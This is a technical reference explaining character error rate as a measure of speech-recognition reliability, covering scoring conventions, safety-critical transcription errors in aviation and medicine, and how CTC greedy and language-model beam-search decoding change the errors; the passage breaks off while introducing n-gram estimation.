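# Character error rate as a measure of speech-recognition reliability, and the effect of language-model decoding

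## How speech recognisers write text and how the text is scored

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into written text. Captions, voice assistants, dictation software and the note-taking tools used in doctors' surgeries all depend on it. Researchers test a recogniser by running it on recordings that people have transcribed and counting the differences between the two texts. Character error rate (CER) is the number of character errors in the recogniser's text divided by the number of characters in the human transcript. Word error rate (WER), which is better known, is the same measure for words.

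Error rates on standard English tests are now low. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports a WER of around 4.4% for the best systems on a popular public leaderboard. In 2005 the best systems had a WER of 20 to 30%. Over the same period, recognisers have spread from convenience uses to higher-stakes work, including, according to Harrington and colleagues, healthcare, probation and policing. People in these fields act on the text, often without checking the recording.

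### From sound to text

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short slices. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes systems with one slice every 10 or 20 milliseconds. An average word in English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, so it spans at least a dozen slices.

The acoustic model is a neural network that gives, for each of these slices, a probability to every symbol in its inventory, which may consist of letters, characters or short pieces of text. At the start of the word "five", the letter "f" might get 70%, "v" 15%, and the other letters very little. The result is a table with a column for every slice and a row for every symbol, and many different texts are compatible with the same table. *Typhoon ASR Edge* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a Thai recogniser with one column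 every 80 milliseconds and an inventory of 2,048 text pieces, each about three characters long.

A language model adds information about which words tend to follow which. Engineers estimate it from written text alone, and it gives a probability to any string of words, fairly high for "roast beef" and very low for "rose beef". Adding one is useful, according to Jurafsky and Martin, because plain text is far easier to find than transcribed speech, so the language model can draw on much more language than the acoustic model's training recordings contain. Some recognisers have no separate language model. In Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI, a single network learns to do the work of both models from transcribed recordings.

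When the acoustic and language models are separate, engineers have to decide how much weight to give each one. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) describes the usual method, which multiplies the acoustic probability of a candidate text by its language-model probability raised to a power, and applies a correction for length. The power sets the language model's weight, and engineers choose it by trying values on separate recordings.

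Changing the language model's weight can change the output even when the recording and the acoustic model stay the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the acoustic model gives "five" a probability of 0.5 and "nine" a probability of 0.4 at the same point in a recording. The language model, built from text in which "nine thousand" is the more common phrase, gives "five" 0.2 and "nine" 0.4. With a weight of zero, the language model has no effect and the output is "five". With a weight of one, the products are 0.10 for "five" and 0.16 for "nine", so the output is "nine". With a weight of a quarter, they are about 0.33 and 0.32, so the output is "five" again.

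Real systems also differ in this way. Hugging Face's online course page *Evaluation metrics for ASR* compares two recognisers' transcripts of one audiobook clip. The reader says "Christmas and roast beef looming before us, similes drawn from eating". Wav2Vec2, which writes letters close to the sound, produced "CHRISTMAUS AND ROSE BEEF" and, later, "SIMALYIS DRAWN". Whisper got "Christmas and roast beef" right but wrote "similarly is drawn". Both got "similes" wrong, but Whisper's error is harder to notice because it consists of ordinary English words. The two systems also differ in design and training data, so the clip can't show how much of the contrast comes from knowledge of language.

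Sirichotedumrong and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same audio and network in both runs. In one run, they gave the decoding software, which turns the probability table into text, a list of names and special terms to look for. With the list, the share of those terms transcribed correctly rose from 32.7% to 87.8%. The exact gain may not carry over to real callers, because about two thirds of the test utterances were synthetic speech.

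### Counting the errors

Scoring starts from a reference transcript, which is a human transcript that researchers take as correct. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with the sentence "I was at home". The output "He was at home" contains a substitution, "I was home" a deletion, and "I was not at home" an insertion. Each output has one error against four words in the reference, so the WER is 25% in all three cases, although only the deletion leaves the meaning more or less intact.

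The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one into the other. The distance between "five" and "nine" is two, because replacing the "f" and the "v" is enough. Deleting all four letters and inserting four new ones would also work, but that takes eight edits. Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician, introduced this distance in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes, and it is often called the Levenshtein distance.

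A computer finds the distance by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two texts. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of the reference and the first j characters of the output. Then

d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the two characters at the end match and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. Once the computer reaches the end of both texts, it has the edit distance, and the route it took gives the number of each kind of error.

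CER is the edit distance over characters divided by the length of the reference:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the reference transcript. WER uses the same formula, with words in place of characters.

Now take an air traffic controller who says "descend to five thousand", and a recogniser that writes "descend to nine thousand".

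| Unit | Errors | Units in the reference | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, with spaces | 2 (f→n, v→n) | 24 | CER 8.3% |
| Words | 1 (five→nine) | 4 | WER 25% |

Twenty-two of the 24 characters are right and the output is a normal instruction, but it is wrong by four thousand feet.

The rate also depends on scoring conventions. If the scorer leaves out the three spaces, N falls to 21 and the CER rises to 9.5%. Hugging Face counts spaces in its worked example, while Sirichotedumrong and colleagues remove them before scoring Thai. Most researchers also apply normalisation, a set of rules that removes harmless differences from both texts before scoring. Jurafsky and Martin list typical rules for English, such as dropping "uh" and "um", treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, writing numbers and amounts in words, and using either British or American spelling throughout. Without such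 rules, "Descend to 5,000" would score badly against "descend to five thousand", although the two mean the same thing.

Normalisation can change the score a lot. Hugging Face scored one set of Whisper transcripts of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and got a WER of 167% before normalisation and 126% after. (Rates above 100% are possible because insertions add errors without adding to N.) The transcripts were useless either way, but the score fell 41 points with no change in the recogniser, which is a good reason to check the normalisation rules behind two published figures before comparing them.

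### Characters or words

WER is the default metric for English. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) attribute its popularity to its simplicity and to the fact that it can be read directly as the expected proportion of wrong words. They still prefer CER, even for English. Hugging Face defends the use of WER because it is stricter. If a recogniser writes "sit" for "sat", WER counts the whole word as wrong, which favours systems that get tense and context right.

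Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so anyone computing a WER for these languages must first split the text into words. Thennal and colleagues point out that this step is subjective and can go wrong. Counting characters avoids it. Jurafsky and Martin follow the convention of reporting WER for English and CER for Mandarin in their survey of results from around 2023 and 2024. The CER for Mandarin was 3.9% for text read aloud and 18.5% for telephone conversations.

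WER can also mislead in languages that put spaces between words. *Common Voice* (2019), the paper that introduced a large crowd-sourced collection of recordings, recommends CER for Turkish and for Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia. Both languages express in one long word what English expresses in several, so an error in one ending makes the whole word count as wrong. Variation in spelling can also inflate WER. Thennal and colleagues give a Māori sentence in which the word for "computer" can be written "rorohiko" or "roro hiko". Scoring one spelling against the other gives a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%, although neither text contains a mistake.

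CER is also common for low-resource languages, which have little transcribed speech to train on. *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025) reports recognisers for Yan-nhangu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, trained on at most 156 minutes of data. Many of the recordings were single words, so the models were poor at placing spaces. This distorted the WER, so the researchers chose their best models by CER. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) also found CER steadier than WER when training data was scarce, but notes that CER gives every character substitution the same weight.

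CER and WER can differ widely on the same output. *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language* (2026) describes the first recogniser for Basaà, a language of Cameroon, trained on about 14 hours of audio. Its CER was 3.51% and its WER 14.13%. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that the errors are small and local, often a single accent or tone mark. That is plausible, but Basaà spelling marks tone because it can distinguish one word from another, so even one wrong tone mark can change the meaning.

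For speakers of many languages, then, CER is likely to be the main measure available of how good a recogniser is. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had no speech recognition before, and evaluates it by CER.

### Safety-critical transcription

Most transcription errors cost somebody a little time. Transcription is safety-critical when its errors can lead to physical harm if nobody catches them.

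Air traffic control is the clearest case. Controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them back so that both sides can notice a misunderstanding. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, built a system that transcribes these exchanges and checks whether the pilot has repeated critical instructions correctly. The system's WER was 16.70%, which reflects how much harder noisy radio and fast, specialised speech are to transcribe than the recordings behind the leaderboard figures. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, explain that a wrong callsign can send a clearance to the wrong aircraft, and a wrong runway can lead an aircraft to enter a runway without permission.

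The main new use of speech recognition in medicine is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About 40% of British GPs have said they used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. The research behind *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, began after patients reported that scribes were putting errors into their records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the cases the watchdog collected. A patient was wrongly informed that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result, "null demyelination". Scribes summarise as well as transcribe, and Stanciuc's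 account doesn't make clear at which stage the word was lost. If it was lost in transcription, the error was five characters including the space, which would be 0.25% of a 2,000-character letter.

Emergency calls are a third setting. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 recognisers on conversations held between emergency medical technicians and bystanders before the ambulance arrives. The most important words in these conversations describe the patient's symptoms.

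The usual safeguard in such work is to have a person check the text, but Harrington and colleagues doubt that this is as reliable as it sounds. They cite studies of forensic audio in which seeing a transcript first influenced what people heard in the recording. A checker who reads "nine thousand" first may well hear "nine thousand" even if the speaker said something else. Plausible errors are therefore more dangerous than obvious ones, and decoding with a language model tends to produce plausible words.

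A transcript is reliable if a pilot, nurse or dispatcher could act on it without replaying the audio. The descent instruction shows that a transcript with a low CER can still contain a dangerous error, but it is only one sentence. A hospital or an aviation authority needs to know whether, over thousands of recordings, recognisers with a lower CER also make fewer of the errors that hurt people, and whether that still holds once a language model has changed the kind of error they make.

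## What the character error rate counts and what it leaves out

### Equal weights

Every wrong character adds the same amount to the CER. Suppose a doctor dictates "he has no chest pain" and the recogniser drops the "no". Counting spaces, it has deleted three of 20 characters, so the CER of the sentence is 15%. In a 1,000-character note with no other mistakes, the same error gives a CER of 0.3%. Writing "hypotension" (low blood pressure) for "hypertension" (high blood pressure) takes two edits, which alone would give a note of that length a CER of 0.2%.

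Harmless differences can raise the CER far more. Thennal and colleagues give more pairs like their Māori one, in which both versions are correct. The English pair starts from "The colour drained from his face; he immediately apologised." The other version uses American spelling for two words, replaces the semicolon with a full stop, and capitalises the first letter of "he". These four edits in 60 characters give a CER of 6.7%, and the WER is 44.4%. A Mandarin pair, with one version in simplified and the other in traditional characters, has a CER of 37.5%, and an Arabic pair has 40%.

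The WER was 100% for both the Mandarin and the Arabic pair, which supports Thennal and colleagues' preference for CER, as do their human ratings. But a flawless Mandarin transcript can have a CER more than a hundred times that of the note with the missing "no".

To reflect how much damage each error does, the character error rate would need weights that depend on the sentence as well as the character. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) gives an example from optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text and uses the same error rate. In two Vietnamese lines, the software misread "ấ" as "á". In one line this turned "đấng" ("being") into "đáng" ("worthy"), and readers could work out the right word from the sentence. In the other it turned Tấm, the heroine of a folk tale, into Tám, another Vietnamese name, and readers had no way to recover the original.

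### Rates above 100%

Insertions can push the rate above 100%, as in the Dhivehi transcripts, and the rate has no upper limit. Suppose a controller says "say again", which has nine characters counting the space, and the recogniser gets stuck and writes it 20 times. The output has 199 characters, 190 of them insertions, so the CER is 2,111%.

Recognisers do get stuck in loops like this. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, tested 28 models on 50 low-resource languages, using 25 clips per language. A few loops were enough to move a language's CER by tens of points between one round of training and the next. Zolkepli therefore capped each clip's errors at the length of its reference, so a looping clip counts as one complete failure and the "say again" clip would score 100%.

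The cap keeps a handful of clips from swamping an average, but it also hides a real difference between recognisers, as three of Zolkepli's models show:

| Recogniser | CER with cap | CER without cap | Looping clips (of 1,250) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 54.6% | 89.7% | 154 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 55.7% | 56.4% | 0 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 84.9% | 135.2% | 146 |

Whisper is slightly ahead of Parakeet with the cap but 33 points behind without it. The cap also gives the same 100% error rate to a blank output and to a paragraph of invented text. In a medical record, the blank is much safer because anyone can see that something is missing.

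*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found a similar pattern across several versions of a model. The mean CER tripled from one version to another while the median barely changed, because the transcripts of a few percent of the clips were more than twice as long as the phrase. The paper recommends publishing both figures, which seems to me the minimum for anyone relying on single transcripts.

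A clip without speech has no CER of its own, because N is zero. A test that averages CER clip by clip therefore has to leave such clips out, so it doesn't count any text a model invents for them. The same paper reports that every version of OpenAI's Whisper it tested wrote something for each of 4,421 clips that contained no speech.

### Pooling and averaging

A published CER nearly always combines many clips, and there are two common ways to combine them. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) gives both formulas, where clip i has eᵢ errors and Nᵢ reference characters, and there are n clips:

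pooled CER = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / (N₁ + … + Nₙ)

averaged CER = (e₁/N₁ + … + eₙ/Nₙ) / n

Researchers also call these micro- and macro-averages. Pooling gives every character the same weight, and averaging gives every clip the same weight. The same choice arises with speakers or languages in place of clips. Take an invented consultation in which the doctor does most of the talking:

| Speaker | Characters | Errors | CER |
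| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Patient | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Averaged over speakers | | | 16% |

The pooled figure is the right one for estimating how many corrections a typist would have to make, but it is a poor guide to whether the recogniser can transcribe patients' speech. Even the averaged figure is only about half the patient's true error rate.

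Whether CER is pooled across speakers or averaged with equal weight for each speaker can also affect whether one system clearly beats another. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compares ways of adapting a recogniser to people with dysarthria, a condition in which poor muscle control makes speech unclear. On recordings of six speakers, one method had a clear lead in pooled CER, but the lead was no longer statistically reliable when each speaker had equal weight. Five speakers did better with that method. The sixth did worse by 1.12 points but had contributed little text, so that result had little effect on the pooled CER.

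Averaging, however, gives very short clips too much weight, because they count as much as long ones. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of text that speech recognisers invented, the WERs of single clips cluster at multiples of 100% because many references contain only a few words. A clip with a one-word reference can score 0%, 100% or 200%, but nothing in between.

An average CER across languages can hide languages on which a system fails completely. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition for multilingual recognisers, therefore scores each system on its 15 worst languages as well as on its mean. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes an entry with a CER of 27.4% on average and 82.5% on its 15 worst languages.

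### Punctuation, spaces and numbers

Normalisation rules can hide real errors. One common rule deletes punctuation, which, applied literally, turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg". If the speaker says "1.5 mg" and the system writes "15 mg", the transcript is scored as perfect despite the tenfold error in the dose. *OpenWER* (2026) points out more generally that processing text before scoring destroys information about accuracy, and proposes separate scores for punctuation and capital letters.

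Removing spaces can also hide errors. In English, "the pain is now here" and "the pain is nowhere" become identical without their spaces. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) has a good reason to compute a CER without spaces, because writers of Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin often divide words differently, and these differences can outnumber the real errors. The paper uses this figure only alongside WER.

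Some normalization rules damage the text. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) examines the rules that OpenAI published with Whisper, which other developers have since adopted. For languages other than English, the rules replace a whole class of Unicode marks with spaces, and in many Indian scripts that class includes the vowel signs. On one test set, the rules cut the WER of a small Whisper model by 5.1 points in English, but by 152.2 points in Malayalam, from 287.4%. The rules split Malayalam words into separate consonants, which increased the number of "words" in the reference and so lowered the rate. CER calculated after these rules would not count the vowel errors. Dhivehi also writes its vowels as attached signs, so the 41-point fall in Hugging Face's Dhivehi score probably has the same cause, at least in part.

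How a program defines a character can change the error rate. Nguyen and Zang point out that many programs count Unicode code points, the units in which computers store text. An accented letter can be one code point or several, depending on how somebody typed it.

Numbers are a particular problem because some recognisers write them as digits and others as words. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with digits and one with words, and got a WER of about 2.2% between them. Converting all numbers to digits should remove this difference, but Whisper's English rules for doing so often fail. They turn "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" and "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which gives a correct transcript a WER of 66%.

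Kacprzak and Fraś also show that number formats can reverse a ranking. They ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, once as usual and once with a prompt that encouraged it to spell numbers out. Against a reference with spelled-out numbers, the prompted run was slightly better, with a WER of 8.38% against 8.46%. After they converted the numbers in both texts to digits, the prompted run was worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%.

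### More than one correct spelling

A single reference transcript works badly for languages in which many words have several correct spellings. In Japanese, the best-known case, the word "dame" ("not allowed") can correctly be written in either of two syllabic scripts or in Chinese characters. *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition* (Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa, 2023) describes a scoring method that accepts such variants. It expands the reference into a network of valid spellings, finds the route closest to the recogniser's output, and counts errors against that route. This lowered CER by 2.4 to 3.1 points, depending on the task. On voice searches, CER fell from 9.62% to 7.20%, so about a quarter of the apparent errors were valid spellings.

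Lenient scoring can accept too much, however. The Japanese word "umai" can mean "skilful" or "delicious", and each meaning has its own spelling in Chinese characters. If the reference uses the neutral syllabic spelling, the software has to infer the intended meaning to determine which variants to accept. Human raters judged a little over 95% of the software's variants valid. Accepting the others may count a real mistake as correct.

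The effect can be much larger in medicine. In *When Multiple Scripts Matter*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on 316 Korean medical dialogues voiced with synthetic speech. Korean clinicians use many English terms, such as "brace", and may write them in Latin letters or in Korean script. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a CER of 24.23% when only the original form counted as correct, but 4.86% on the same output when either form was accepted for medical terms, numbers and units. A hospital that saw only the first figure might well reject a usable system.

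Scoring software can also introduce the mismatch. *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?* (2026) describes a Cantonese competition in which the official program converted the recogniser's output to simplified characters but left the reference alone, so correct output lost points wherever the reference had traditional characters.

### From wrong characters to wrong words

People who see a CER of 10% may assume that about a tenth of the words are wrong. A simple model gives a very different answer. Suppose that each character is wrong with probability c, independently of the others. A character is then right with probability 1 − c, and all L characters of a word are right with probability (1 − c) multiplied by itself L times. So

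P(word wrong) = 1 − (1 − c)^L

For a CER of 10% and a five-letter word, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The model leaves out insertions and spaces, but it gives an idea of how quickly the risk rises with the length of the word:

| CER | 2 letters ("no") | 5 letters | 10 letters | 19 letters ("hydrochlorothiazide") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 62.3% |
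| 10% | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 86.5% |

If the model were right, a recogniser with a CER of 5% would misspell hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug, more than half the time.

Real errors are not independent, though. *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition* (2009) assumes independence for printed text but says this is "not exactly true", since local noise can damage several characters of a word in the same way. Speech has the same problem, because a cough or a burst of radio static lasts longer than one letter. Many recognisers also output several characters at a time, so one wrong choice produces several wrong characters.

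*Match ‘em* (Parsons, Kvale and colleagues, 2025) has figures that can be used to check how strong this clustering is. It reports how many characters differed when two recognisers replaced English words with other words. Only 26% of the replacements differed by a single character under the standard method of pairing words, and 37% did under the paper's own method, which is better at matching similar words. If character errors were independent and the CER were 10%, the share would be about 80% for five-letter words and 60% for ten-letter words, and a lower CER would raise it further. So when a recogniser gets a word wrong, it usually gets several letters wrong.

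When errors cluster, fewer words are wrong, but each wrong word contains more errors. A transcript of 200 five-letter words with 100 wrong letters has a CER of 10% if spaces don't count. If each error falls in a different word, half the words are wrong, mostly with visible misspellings. If the errors were independent, about 82 words would be wrong. If they fill 20 words completely, only a tenth of the words are wrong, but those words have none of their original letters left. The CER is the same in all three cases, but a reader would experience them very differently.

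Published pairs of CER and WER lie between these extremes. The English recogniser in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* had a CER of 16.7% and a WER of 51.1%, while the formula gives a WER of 60% for five-letter words. It is therefore reasonable to use the formula as a warning that a modest CER can mean many wrong words, but not to calculate the WER.

### Distance in sound, confidence and visibility

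CER also doesn't measure how far the recogniser was from the right sound. Replacing "p" with "b" counts as one error, the same as replacing "p" with "a", even though "p" and "b" differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate and "p" and "a" have almost nothing in common.

*Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* measures this distance directly. Its feature error rate describes each sound by 24 features, such as voicing, the position of the tongue and tone. The cost of a substitution is the share of the relevant features that differ, so "b" for "p" costs about 0.08 instead of 1. The tone error rate is the same calculation for tone alone. The best models gave these results for Yoruba and for Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language:

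| Language | WER | CER | Feature error rate | Tone error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | 15.1% | 37.2% |
| Uneme | 99.7% | 46.1% | 26.7% | 40.2% |

The model got almost every Uneme word wrong but about three quarters of the sound features right. A developer can see from this that the model has learned much of the sound system and needs the most help with tone. The result is less reassuring for people who read the transcripts, because tone distinguishes words in both languages, as it does in Basaà. Small sound errors can also be serious in English, where "hypotension" sounds much like "hypertension".

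CER leaves out the recogniser's confidence too, because it is calculated from the finished text. A wrong drug name adds the same amount to the CER whether the acoustic model assigned it a probability of 51% or 99%, although software could have flagged the 51% case for a human to check.

CER also doesn't depend on whether a reader would notice the mistake. Nguyen and Zang compare "strategicallv", which anyone can correct, with "ACFD" for "AGFD", which changes the name of an agency without looking like an error. They had a language model grade each error on a five-level scale, from cosmetic differences to text that reads perfectly but is false. For whole passages, the grades were no improvement on ordinary CER after normalisation, which followed readers' ratings at least as well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

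The grades were much more useful for finding the worst errors. When Nguyen and Zang sorted a set of single errors by severity, the top tenth contained 81 to 92% as much damage as the readers' own top tenth, depending on the language. When they sorted the errors by how much each added to the CER of its line, the top tenth contained only 29 to 55% as much.

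## How greedy decoding and language-model decoding work

The errors in a transcript depend partly on decoding, the step that turns the acoustic model's table of probabilities into one text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol for each slice of audio. Language-model decoding compares longer stretches of text and adds a score for how plausible each is as language.

### Paths and blanks

The difference is clearest in recognisers that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Graves, Fernández and colleagues introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006). Human transcripts give the letters of a recording but not their timing, and CTC does not require the timing. In addition to letters, the network can output a blank symbol, which stands for no letter.

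A path has one symbol for each slice. To turn a path into text, the software merges any run of the same symbol into one and then deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, the path "ffiif-tte-een" becomes "fifteen". The blank between the e's keeps them from merging into one letter. Without it, the path "ffiif-tteeeen" becomes "fiften".

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The probability of a text is the sum over every path that collapses to it:

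p(text) = sum of p(path) over all paths that collapse to the text

The sum can have many terms. If the word "five" lasts 12 slices, 12,870 different paths spell it. Training raises this sum for the correct text, regardless of which paths contribute.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each slice. This produces the most probable path, which is not always the most probable text. FRDCSA's *CTCDecoder*, the documentation for a set of decoding programs, has an example with two slices. In each slice, the blank has a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" has a probability of 0.4.

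| Path | Probability | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blank, blank | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (nothing) |
| blank, a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| a, blank | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| a, a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |

Greedy decoding chooses the path of two blanks, which has a probability of 0.36, and outputs no text. The text "a" has a total probability of 0.64, but that total is split among three paths, each less probable than the two blanks.

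How often the best path and the best text differ in real speech depends on how strongly the network favors one symbol in each slice. Graves and colleagues observed that trained CTC networks tend to produce a sharp spike in probability for each symbol, with high-probability blanks in between. When one symbol in every slice has a probability close to 1, a single path has nearly all the probability, so the best path gives the best text. The two are more likely to differ where the audio is unclear.

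Bataev, Andrusenko and colleagues (2025), in *NGPU-LM*, compared greedy decoding of a CTC recogniser with a wider search that used no language model. Both gave a WER of 24.88% on spoken commands and 6.75% on financial calls. That suggests the two-slice problem is rare, but some of the agreement may come from how the search scored each text. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, say that decoders usually save time by using only the best path for each text instead of summing all of them. Without a language model, a search of that kind can't improve on the greedy path. Graves and colleagues summed the paths and reported that their search generally did better than greedy decoding.

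Speed is the main argument for greedy decoding. In the financial test by Bataev and colleagues, it processed 3,311 seconds of audio per second of computing time, against 1,294 for a search with a language model. But the gap is closing: *FlexCTC* (Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that runs entirely on a graphics processor and, with large batches and a small beam, is only about 10% slower than greedy decoding.

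### Prefix beam search

Finding the most probable text for certain would mean checking far too many candidates, as Likhomanenko, Lugosch and Collobert explain in *Unsupervised ASR via Cross-Lingual Pseudo-Labeling* (2023). Decoders therefore use a beam search, which is an approximation. Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues (2014), in *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs*, describe a version for CTC called prefix beam search. It goes through the slices in order and keeps a list of prefixes, which are possible beginnings of the transcript. At each slice, it does the following:

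1. It combines every prefix on the list with every symbol. A blank leaves the prefix unchanged, and a new letter makes it longer.
2. It adds up the probabilities of all the routes that lead to the same prefix.
3. It keeps the most probable prefixes, up to a fixed number called the beam width, and deletes the rest.

A repeated symbol can stand for one letter or two. If a prefix ends in "e" and the symbol in the next slice is also "e", it counts as a second "e", as in "fifteen", only if there was a blank in between. Otherwise the two merge. The algorithm therefore stores two probabilities for every prefix, one for routes that end in a blank and one for routes that end in a letter.

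In the two-slice example, the list after the first slice contains the empty prefix (0.6) and "a" (0.4). Three routes lead to "a" in the second slice. An "a" can extend the empty prefix (0.24), a blank can leave the prefix "a" unchanged (0.24), or a second "a" can merge with the first (0.16). The total is 0.64, against 0.36 for the empty prefix, so the search returns "a".

Beam widths vary widely. Hannun and colleagues kept 200 prefixes, while Bataev and colleagues kept four. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, which describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu, typically kept between 1,000 and 8,000. A narrow beam is faster, but the search may discard the beginning of the correct transcript before reaching the evidence that supports it. On medical recordings, Grigoryan and colleagues cut the WER from 13.82% to 13.17% by widening the beam from 4 to 128 with the same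 language model.

### Adding the language model's score

Because a beam search compares several texts, it can also take into account how plausible each one is. The method is the weighted multiplication from the start of this reference, but decoders work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. *Deep Speech* gives the usual form of the score:

score = log p_acoustic(text) + α · log p_LM(text) + β · (number of words)

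Here α is the weight of the language model. The higher it is, the more acoustic evidence it takes to support an unusual phrase.

The last term, β, is a bonus for each word. Each added word multiplies the language-model probability by a number below one, so without a correction the score would favour short texts, as Jung, Kim and Kim note in *Back from the Future* (2021). If a typical word has a language-model log-probability of −5 and α is 0.5, each word lowers the score by 2.5 points, and a β of 2 offsets most of that. If β is too high, the search becomes more likely to insert short words that nobody said. The details differ between systems. Grigoryan and colleagues, for example, count text pieces instead of words.

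In an invented example, a doctor dictates a dose of fifteen milligrams, and the search has narrowed the number to "fifteen" or "fifty". The choice between them can depend on α. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| | "fifteen" | "fifty" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acoustic log-probability | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Language-model log-probability | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| Score with α = 0.25 | **−3.75** | −3.85 |
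| Score with α = 0.5 | −5.5 | **−5.1** |

Each candidate is one word, so β adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect the choice. "Fifteen" is about 1.8 times as probable as "fifty" on the acoustic evidence, but the language model makes "fifty" about 7.4 times as probable as "fifteen". The scores are equal at α = 0.3, and the decoder correctly chooses "fifteen" below that value. Above it, the decoder chooses "fifty", which makes the transcribed dose more than three times too high.

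Noise can change the result even if α stays the same. Suppose the acoustic log-probabilities of the two words differ by only 0.2 in a noisier room, instead of 0.6. The scores are then equal at α = 0.1, so the decoder with α = 0.25, which was right in the quiet room, now writes "fifty". As the acoustic evidence gets weaker, the transcript depends more on what doctors usually dictate and less on what this doctor said.

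Likhomanenko, Lugosch and Collobert give an example of how much a language model can change the output. They gave a recogniser trained on English the Swahili sentence "kamwe vilio havizuii jambo". Greedy decoding produced "kam me vileo havizui jamba", which is close to the sound. With an English language model, the same acoustic model produced "come maybe little havizutamba". With a Swahili language model, it produced "kamwe vilio havijui jambo", which is correct except for "havijui", a different verb.

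### Choosing α and β

Engineers tune β together with α on recordings kept out of both the training and test data. Likhomanenko, Synnaeve and Collobert (2019), in *Who Needs Words?*, tried up to 100 random settings for each configuration, with α between 0 and 5 and β between −5 and 5, and kept the setting with the lowest WER. Zolkepli tuned for 50 low-resource languages and arrived at an α of 0.25 for all three CTC models tested, with a word bonus of 1 or 2. Jung and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2 without tuning, because they were comparing language models and didn't need the best possible score.

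These values don't transfer well from one system to another. A good α depends on how confident the acoustic model is and how closely the language model's training text resembles the speech. It also depends on the held-out recordings. If they are clearer than the recordings the system will process in use, tuning won't reveal the problem in the noisy room.

If engineers tune for the lowest WER, they will choose a setting that corrects ten articles but introduces errors in two doses over one that leaves all 12 words unchanged. Engineers could tune on doses or callsigns instead, but none of the systems above was tuned this way.

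### Estimating an n-gram model

The language model in most of these systems is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it. A 4-gram model uses the previous three words. The probability of a word is, to begin with, a simple proportion:

p(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

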